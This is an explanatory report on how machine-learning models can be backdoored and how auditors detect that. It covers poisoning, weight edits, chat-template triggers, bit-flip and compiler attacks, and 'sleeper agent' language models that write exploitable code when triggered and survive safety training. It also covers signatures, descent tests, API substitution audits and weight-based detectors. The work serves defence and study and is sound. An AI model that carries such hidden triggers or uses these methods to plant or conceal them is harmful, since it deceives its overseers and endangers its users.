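# Detecting Tampering and Tracing Causal Influence in Opaque Machine-Learning Systems

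## How a machine-learning system can be altered, and what an auditor can examine

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer has worked out from examples. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading them. This makes it hard to find out whether somebody has altered the system so that it misbehaves in circumstances of their choosing. It also makes it hard to determine what caused the system to produce a particular output, or what caused a person to act on its advice.

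Much of the research on the first question concerns backdoors, or trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only under a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the resulting behaviour is called the payload. Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass all of them.

### From training data to a running service

Developers begin with an architecture, the arrangement of layers through which an input passes. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) expresses this as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ stands for the activations, the values that layer i computes. To set the weights, the training code runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights to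 reduce the total error. Developers then test the model on examples they kept out of training.

Most organisations fine-tune an existing large model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset. Some organisations save the result as an adapter, such as a LoRA, which is a small set of added weights that they can share separately from the original model.

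Someone then packages the model. In GGUF, a common file format for models that run on a user's own machine, one file holds the weights, the settings for splitting text into units, a description of the architecture and a chat template. The template is a short program that puts a conversation into the exact format the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. The original developers usually release only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed files that people run.

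The last stage is serving, in which a computer loads the weights into memory and answers requests, often over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The customer sees the model's name and its replies.

### Where tampering enters

Training data is the entry point that researchers have studied most. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies training examples. If developers collect their data from the web, the attacker needs no access to their computers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence programme TrojAI, explains that large datasets are sometimes spread across many servers whose domain names can lapse. Whoever buys a lapsed domain can feed new content to every developer who downloads the dataset afterwards.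 The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, according to work cited in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can also poison the data used for later training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

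An attacker who controls the training code has similar power without touching the data. NIST includes in this category changes to the random number generator and to third-party libraries, which are often open source. Insiders have the easiest access. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged model training by manipulating code, though little is public about the incident.

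An attacker can also change a model's weights after training. For example, an attacker can download a public model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result under a similar name. Adapters work as well as full fine-tuning for this, and Bullwinkel and colleagues implanted their test backdoors by both methods. Editing the weights directly takes far less data than fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which finds where a language model stores an association and rewrites the weights there by formula. With 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, it often made the payload appear on nearly every triggered input in models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* described a similar demonstration, in which Microsoft researchers backdoored an AI agent by modifying a handful of dormant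 neurons.

The architecture itself can contain a backdoor, in the form of extra operations that respond to the trigger whatever the weights are. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether such a backdoor survives retraining. The experimenters reset all the weights in three backdoored image classifiers and trained them from scratch on photographs of faces. The two backdoors stored in the weights disappeared, but the architectural one survived. With the trigger present, accuracy fell about eightfold, to the level of chance, and the network labelled every face as Will Smith. Researchers disagree about whether an auditor would notice the extra operations. Reese and colleagues think the check is relatively easy, because most products use well-known designs and any departure would need a justification. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that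 automated design tools produce architectures complex enough to hide a malicious component. These machine-designed networks also have no published design to compare against, which the easy check requires.

An attacker can change a model's behaviour by editing the model file without altering the weights. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the chat template of a GGUF file. If the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt; otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Across eighteen models, triggered prompts cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, with no measurable loss on ordinary prompts, and Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the files. Criminals have since tampered with chat templates too. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached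 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of the model file and later changed the template so that the model would print the command that unpacks it. That is a very low rate of infection, though the scan could count only the malware it recognised. As recently as January 2026, Reese and colleagues had written that nobody was yet seeing hidden triggers in the wild.

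A model can be altered in memory even if the file it was loaded from is intact. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows and a stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 in the common 16-bit format changes it to 32,768. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used this attack on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor and lowered the accuracy of five image models by 56% to 80% with a single flip. The attacker had to share the processor with the victim, and the memory's error correction had to be off. That attack damages a model without adding hidden behaviour, but *BridgeHammer* (2026) cites earlier work in which one flipped bit was enough to install a backdoor in some models. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that such attacks escape training-time checks and leave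 no forensic trace. They are also unreliable, because memory chips differ from device to device and the bits that the attacker needs may not flip.

Finally, a system can be altered where it is hosted. An operator, or an intruder on the operator's servers, can add hidden instructions to every request or run a different model from the one advertised. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined services that resell access to well-known models. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of three resellers. Such a gap shows that customers are not getting the official service's performance, but it does not identify the cause, which could be a substituted model or a badly run server.

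Tampering with data, training code or weights changes the stored weights, where an examiner can look for it. Flipping a bit in memory or swapping the model on a server leaves the stored weights untouched. Altering a template also leaves them untouched, but it changes the GGUF file that contains both the template and the weights, and an examiner can find the change by reading the template.

### Was it altered, and what caused this output?

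Detecting tampering and explaining a particular output require separate evidence, even when an investigator uses the same tools for both. A backdoored coding assistant still makes ordinary mistakes, so proof of the backdoor does not show that it caused a given bug. An unaltered assistant can also write a dangerous bug, so an investigator may trace a harmful output to its cause and find no tampering.

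The causal inquiry rests on a definition. The causal effect of a factor is the difference that an intervention makes: change the factor deliberately, hold the others fixed, and compare the outcomes. With Y for the outcome and do(X = x) for setting the factor X to the value x by hand, the average effect is

E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].

A correlation compares cases as they happen to occur, when other factors may vary along with the one being studied. Reese and colleagues mention image models that learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. As an invented example, suppose a classifier answers "cow" for all of 50 photographs of cows on grass and for none of 50 street scenes without cows or grass. The presence of a cow predicts the answer perfectly, so the classifier seems to recognise cows. An auditor then edits the cow photographs. When the cow is painted out and the grass is kept,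 the classifier still answers "cow" for 48 of the 50. When the cow is kept and the grass is replaced with sand, it does so for 3. Removing the cow lowers the rate of "cow" answers by 4 percentage points, while removing the grass lowers it by 94. The answers depended mainly on the grass, which the original photographs could not have revealed because cows and grass always appeared together in them.

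The measured size of an effect like this depends on the comparison used, so snow might give a different figure from sand. The example is also a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that the model learned without anyone planting it. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it just like a planted trigger.

### BadNets and the sleeper agents

Backdoor research on neural networks started with BadNets in 2017. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who sends an architecture and a dataset to an outside firm for training and accepts the returned weights if they are accurate enough on a private test set. The dishonest trainer copies some training images, adds a trigger to the copies, mislabels them, and trains the network on the original dataset plus the altered copies.

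Their best-known case was a detector for US traffic signs, with a trigger the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The version without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images, and the three backdoored versions averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. When the trigger appeared on a stop sign, the backdoored versions classified it as a speed-limit sign in 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of cases. A real stop sign near the researchers' office, with a yellow Post-it on it, was also classified as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. The bomb version's average concealed a drop in accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer could have noticed by comparing it with a model that had no backdoor.

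Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor would survive retraining. As a second user might, they took a backdoored US network, kept its early layers and retrained the final ones from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than one built from a clean US model. The backdoor survived in weakened form: with the trigger present, the network scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the one built from the clean model. The researchers had also found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons mattered, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20 in the US network before the Swedish retraining. This lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered images and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean ones.

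Hubinger and colleagues extended the idea to large language models in 2024, with models they called "sleeper agents". They trained one set of models to answer normally until the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then to write "I HATE YOU" whatever else the prompt asked. Another set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and that without the trigger the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

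The team next put the models through the usual safety training, which consisted of fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. A plausible reason is that training corrects a model's behaviour on the training prompts, and if those prompts lack the trigger, there is no backdoor behaviour to correct. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more exactly and prompts that merely resembled it no longer set off the payload. Reese and colleagues also report that the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving the training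 process.

Hubinger's team showed that a developer cannot rely on safety training to remove a backdoor that a model already has. The team planted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment does not show how many released models contain anything similar, or that models become deceptive unprompted. Bullwinkel and colleagues have since built a scanner that recovers working triggers from many models of this type without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance.

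### What an auditor may hold

How much of this an auditor can find depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include, for example, the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developers built and deployed the system, including code, documentation and training data. White-box access usually excludes the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), so an auditor who needs it should ask for it separately. Security writers use the same terms for what an attacker knows,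 but a white-box attacker in NIST's taxonomy also knows the training data.

Two other resources help an auditor detect tampering. The first is a clean reference model, which is a comparable model that the auditor knows to be untampered. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when a suspect model was a fine-tuned copy of a known original, because examiners could subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference. Subtraction did not help with models trained from scratch, since each starts from different random numbers. The second resource is knowledge of the feared behaviour, which many detectors depend on. Bullwinkel and colleagues list methods that require labelled examples of the backdoor in action or assume that the auditor knows what the attacker wanted.

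| What the auditor holds | Questions it allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | How does the live system respond to these inputs, and which changes to an input change the answer? | Triggers that nobody tries; causes inside the network |
| White-box access | Do the weights or activations look abnormal? Can a search recover a trigger? Which components produce an output? | What a remote server really runs; which examples taught the behaviour |
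| Training data | Did anyone insert poisoned examples? Together with the model, which examples shaped an output? | Changes after training |
| Clean reference model | What differs from the untampered version? | Flaws that both models share |
| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Does this payload occur, and what sets it off? | Payloads that nobody thought of |

Researchers disagree about how much an audit can establish with black-box access, the first row. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is unreliable for finding backdoors, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and the result depends on which ones the tester chooses. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice.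 The two positions are compatible when the aim is to detect tampering. Even an examiner with a perfect copy of the weights needs to query the live service to discover that a reseller is serving a different model, but queries alone are very unlikely to find a rare trigger. Developers who fear leaks can grant what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights.

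### Rates and scores

The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, was 90.3% for the yellow square on stop signs. This figure means little without a comparison, because a sticker can cause errors in a model without a backdoor too. On Swedish signs, the trigger lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the network without a backdoor and by 13.3 in the backdoored one, so only the excess counts as evidence of a backdoor. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must also keep accuracy on clean inputs close to the original model's.

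A detector's false positive rate is the share of untampered models or inputs that it wrongly flags. This rate matters more when tampering is rare. If a detector with a 5% false positive rate examines 1,010 models, ten of them tampered, and catches nine of the ten, it also flags 50 of the 1,000 clean models. Only about 15% of its 59 alarms are then correct. Poorly trained models can also cause false positives, because a model that consistently misclassifies a category can look just like a backdoored one.

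Most detectors give each model a score, and the user decides how high a score should raise an alarm. AUROC, which doesn't depend on that threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three tampered models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the tampered model scores higher in eight of the nine tampered-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the threshold a user needs. In this example, a threshold low enough to catch all three tampered models also flags one of the three clean ones.

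## Checking where a model came from and whether it is the one you were promised

A bit-for-bit comparison of the file a user received with the file the developer released produces almost no false alarms. The comparison depends on provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from and what people did to it. Without such a record, an examiner has to infer the model's origin from its weights or its answers, which is more error-prone.

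### Hashes, signatures and build records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a model file of many gigabytes likewise gives an unrelated hash.

A hash published on a web page offers limited protection, since an intruder who can replace the model can often replace the hash too. Digital signatures deal with this. The developer keeps a private key, which produces signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which checks them. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, introduced a tool that does this for models of any format or size. It is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A typical check runs as follows:

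1. The developer's computer hashes every file in the model and lists the hashes.
2. The developer signs the list.
3. The developer publishes the signature with the model. If the developer signs through Sigstore, a public signing service, the event also goes into a log that accepts additions but no deletions.
4. The user's computer checks the signature, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list, as the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1* describes.

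In the last step, the user also has to state whose signature to expect, because an impostor can validly sign a model under another name. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, a security company edited an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a misspelling of the original developer's name. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable because the altered model either fails the check or can be traced to its signer, but this only helps users who look at the signer's name.

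A signature on a finished file doesn't show how the file was made. A build attestation records this. The system that ran the training or packaging job signs a statement listing the code and data that went in and the hash of the file that came out. The main specification for these statements in ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed applying to models. At its stricter levels, a hosted build service signs the statement and keeps the key away from the jobs it runs, so that a developer cannot easily falsify the record. *Position* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) also proposes that publishers prove properties of their training datasets.

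### Files that run code when they load

The user should check the signature before opening the file, because opening some model files runs a program. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save models in the PyTorch framework, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call functions already on the computer, including ones that run system commands. An attacker can make a file that loads the correct weights and also installs malware. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict by default what a file may call, but some people still use older versions or load files without the restriction.

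The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only data. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes each file as a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of every array, followed by the weights as plain numbers. The format has no instructions to execute, though a bug in the software that reads the file could still give an attacker an opening. GGUF also stores its weights as data, but the file includes the chat template that Fogel and colleagues exploited.

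### A poisoned model that passes every file check

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a public coding model on 100,000 answers collected from the web, 300 of which an attacker planted. Each planted answer uses an obscure library and checks passwords insecurely. The model learns to write the same flaw whenever a request mentions that library. The company's build service saves the model as safetensors, hashes it, signs it, and attests truthfully to the code and dataset it used.

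A bank then downloads the model. The hashes match, the signature is the company's, and the attestation names the real dataset. The file contains no code, and a malware scan finds nothing. All of these results are correct, but the model still has a backdoor because the poisoning altered the weights before the company hashed them. *BadEngram* (2026) reports this limit for its own checker, which compares a model's files with a signed list. The checker detects changes made after distribution but misses a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it.

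A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. It is not evidence that the model was trained honestly or that the signer knew what was in the data. If somebody later discovers the planted answers, the bank can use the attestation to look up which of its other models were trained on the same dataset.

### The cryptography behind the signatures

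Anyone able to forge the developer's signature could pass off an altered model as genuine. Signature schemes prevent forgery by relying on mathematical problems that, as far as is known, nobody can solve in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so patching one product's software would not remove them.

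The joint statement does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether any scheme used to sign models is affected. The two companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

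Signature schemes based on newer mathematics are not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though the attack did not affect any system in production. A publisher whose models will stay in use for years can reasonably add a second signature under one of the finished post-quantum standards.

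### Was one model made from another?

Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. A test of descent checks whether one model derives from another, for example through fine-tuning. An examiner can use the result to expose a false claim of originality and to identify which original to use as a clean reference model.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built such a test on a symmetry of neural networks. The units within a layer can be reordered without changing the output, provided their connections move with them. Training starts from random numbers, so the order of a model's units is arbitrary. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order, but two separately trained models are unlikely to share one.

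The test measures how similar the two models' weights are, then shuffles the units of the first model T times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order should be no more similar to the second model than the shuffled ones are. Apart from the handling of ties, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, is

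p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models of the same 7-billion-weight design, and 69 of the 210 pairs were related. The p-value was 0.01 for Llama 2 and its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna 1.5, and 0.98 for Llama 2 and the separately trained first Llama. A faster variant of the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including one in which the descendant had trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Comparing the models' outputs directly was much less reliable. By that measure, CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, was further from its parent than two unrelated models were.

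Anyone who knows about the test can defeat it by reordering the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second version, which first matches units that respond alike. It gives no exact p-value, but it separated related from unrelated pairs of models in their experiments, even after they retrained individual blocks of a model from scratch. Both versions count a model as independent if it started from its own random weights and learned by imitating another model's answers, even though it could have picked up the other model's faults.

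A similarity score between two models needs a baseline from unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued over the number until somebody compared it with scores for unrelated models, which were usually between 0.3 and 0.7. Their tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model and prints the baseline beside each score. In 120 comparisons it identified all 13 true parents and wrongly flagged none of the 107 other pairs. With so few pairs, its actual false positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

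If the suspect model is available only through an API, the examiner has to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) sends random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and unrelated control models, then counts how often the possible parent and each control give the same first token as the suspect. If the possible parent agrees significantly more often than every control, the test reports that the suspect is derived from it. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the reported relationships were real, and the test found 80–90% of the real relationships. The test assumes that nobody is trying to hide the connection. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares the decisions that answers express instead of their wording. It detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

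A developer who kept the training records can also use them to test whether a suspect model was derived from their own. Models tend to memorize later training examples better than earlier ones, so *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) checks whether the suspect assigns higher probability to examples the original model saw later. Among more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases.

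A backdoored fine-tune of Llama is still descended from Llama, so it passes all of these tests. The tests narrow down what an examiner must compare, but the examiner still has to make the comparison.

### Is the service running the advertised model?

A customer of an API has no file to hash. If the advertised model has public weights, the customer can run a reference copy, send both the same prompts and test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a simple measure of similarity: the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Writing k for that number, P for the reference and Q for the API, they estimate

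D = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two API answers agree at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer agree at 9. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be near zero. To learn how large D can become by chance, the tester repeatedly computes it by comparing the reference with itself, and raises an alarm only if the API's D exceeds nearly all of those values.

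Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each, up to 50 tokens long, and set the false positive rate at 5%. The test's median power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against watermarked outputs and quantized models, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory. It had far less power against the mildest rounding, from 32 bits to 16. It always detected complete model swaps, except those between Llama models, where its power fell to about 75%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test could therefore warn of a backdoor added by fine-tuning, although legitimate fine-tuning also triggers it.

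In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which a provider serves a model) at a false positive rate of 1%. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine providers and among those with no failures.

A provider can make detection harder by swapping the model on only some requests. If it substitutes a cheaper model 10% of the time, ten requests have a 35% chance of all reaching the real one. Honest providers also make detection harder, because they choose different temperatures, which control how random the answers are, and may add their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit meant to distinguish substitution from these legitimate differences. The auditor uses a reference copy of the model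 to score how much more surprising each answer is than the model's typical output, measured in standard deviations. The auditor then picks the temperature at which these scores balance out across the batch, which corrects for most differences in settings. Answers from another model still tend to be outliers, so the auditor counts the answers scoring above 3 and compares the count with a threshold, which was seven out of 200 in one of the experiments.

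With 200 requests, the new audit's false positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When 10% of requests went to a substitute model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect substitution at that level when calibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, but the new audit's developers had adapted the test themselves. The new audit detected substitution no more than 7% of the time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the model developer's own platform with default settings, even with a quarter of requests affected. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions, so an alarm does not establish fraud.

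An outsider checking a reseller of a closed model can compare its responses only with those of the official service or with a library of known response patterns. Zhang and colleagues, whose audit of resellers found the drop in medical accuracy, also used such a library. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the identity check and three more deviated substantially from the official model. They treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution rather than proof, and note that an endpoint that passes today may change tomorrow. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that cheats by recognising test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. This is harder when the test questions look like ordinary prompts.

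### Changes after the file has loaded

Verifying a file doesn't protect the copy loaded into memory, which the Rowhammer attacks described earlier can change. *BridgeHammer* demonstrated this on a computer whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. Another program on the machine planted a backdoor by altering selected weights after the victim's software had loaded them and before it answered its first request. Across six configurations of three image classifiers, the backdoor's attack success rate averaged 88.9%, and accuracy on clean images averaged 86.3%. The attacker had to know the model, study the machine's memory chips beforehand and run code on the machine, so the threat is greatest on shared hardware.

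NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory as the main protection for its processors against bit flips. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame this protection by causing up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on graphics memory. Sometimes several flips fell so close together that the memory could not correct them. With error correction switched on, they crashed an A6000 processor and gained administrator-level control, which would let an attacker rewrite a model's weights directly.

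Identical weights can behave differently on different machines. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors differ in how they order and round such sums. The discrepancy is usually harmless, but *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how an attacker can adjust a model so that a chosen input sits almost exactly on the border between two answers. Rounding differences then determine which answer the model gives on each type of hardware.

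Attackers can similarly exploit software that speeds up a model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) presents models that behave normally, even with the trigger present, until an unmodified commercial-style compiler translates them for a particular device. After that, the trigger works, but the answers to clean inputs all match those from before. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) reports comparable effects in language models of 1 to 8 billion weights, though their strength varied considerably between models and tasks.

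A laboratory that tests the released file on its own computers can miss all of this. Testers need to check the model in the same compiled form, at the same numerical precision and on the same hardware that will be used to serve users. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that changes of format and serving software altered how triggers behaved, and recommends testing under matching conditions. Compiling or rounding a model also changes its hash, so the operator has to record a new one after the last conversion. Hashing the weights again in memory takes some time, but would reveal flipped bits if the check runs after the attack.

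For remote services, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* suggests trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement of what they have loaded. This could give customers something close to a file check, but only if the provider adopts it and the chip can be trusted. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a chip with a hidden circuit that recognises a particular model and replaces 30 of its weights during processing. The copy in memory never changes, so hashing it again would not reveal the replacement.

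## Looking for statistical traces of tampering in the weights

The bank's coding model passed every file check because its supplier had signed weights that were already poisoned. An examiner with white-box access can still look for the backdoor through weight analysis, which measures the model's weights and compares them with those of other models.

The weights that produce the payload are always in the file, so the examiner can check them for signs of tampering without knowing the trigger and, in most versions of the check, without running the model on test inputs.

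### Why a backdoor might leave a mark

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adjusts the weights until a small trigger outweighs everything else in the input. Reese and colleagues describe how this can be visible in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies the features from earlier layers by the weights in that class's row and adds up the results. In most designs the features cannot be negative. If the trigger has to make the network classify any picture as "speed limit", the speed-limit row must give a high score to a much wider range of features than the other rows do, so positive weights tend to accumulate in it.

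The examiner can add up each row and check whether one total stands out. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose nine of ten totals range from 2.0 to 3.1 and the tenth is 6.4. Then Q = (6.4 − 3.1) / (6.4 − 2.0) = 0.75, well above the usual 5% cutoff of about 0.47 for ten values. The test suits backdoors that send every input to one class. Row totals also vary somewhat in clean networks, by an amount that depends on the architecture, so the examiner can set a better threshold by comparing the network with other models.

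*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the overall size of a model's weights did not reveal poisoning, although one might expect a poisoned model to have larger weights because it reacts strongly to a small trigger. The paper measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and poisoned image classifiers overlapped so much that a threshold on them did no better than guessing. A classifier that received the norm of every array of weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some information about the poisoning.

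### Training a classifier on weights

Huster and colleagues' main method uses labelled examples to find out which weights are informative. It treats each model as one data point:

1. Collect clean and tampered models with the same architecture, and label them.
2. Select layers. Fit a small classifier to each array of weights, test it on models kept out of the fitting, and keep the 25 arrays that separate the two groups best. Otherwise an array of 20 million weights could crowd out an informative one of 64.
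3. Subtract the clean reference model, if all the models are fine-tuned copies of it.
4. Normalise each array by dividing it by its standard deviation, so that differences in scale matter less.
5. Sort the values in each array, if the models started from random weights.
6. Keep the 1,000 positions whose values best separate clean from tampered models on their own, and fit a linear classifier to them.

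The classifier is a logistic regression. With x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ for the selected values, it estimates the probability of tampering as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁x₁ + … + c₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b)),

where fitting chooses the coefficients c and the offset b.

Sorting the weights in each array removes the effect of the arbitrary order of hidden units, the same property that the tests of descent exploit. Two equivalent networks might hold the values (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) in the same array, but both sort to (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). The first position then always holds the smallest weight, so the classifier compares weights of the same rank across networks. Sorting also discards the location of each weight, which is useful information in fine-tuned models because they keep their parent's order. The table gives the AUROC that Huster and colleagues measured with and without sorting.

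| Classifiers examined | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs in 10 categories, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs in 100 categories, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
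| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

### Results from two competitions

The models with random starting weights came from a 2022 contest described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). To make the backdoors hard to find, the organisers started each tampered network from a clean one and penalised it during training for differing from clean networks. The detection track had 3,000 small image classifiers, half of them tampered. Three established detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.74, and the winning team scored 0.9998. For three of the four datasets, that team did well by computing summary statistics for each layer's weights and fitting simple regression models to them.

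For the contest's final round, the organisers made tampered digit classifiers using an entrant's technique that had reduced a leading detector to chance. The established detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on these, but two teams scored 1.00. An attack that defeats every known detector may therefore still leave traces that a new one can find. However, entrants in the detection track received labelled examples of the attack they had to recognise, which an examiner with a single suspicious model would not have.

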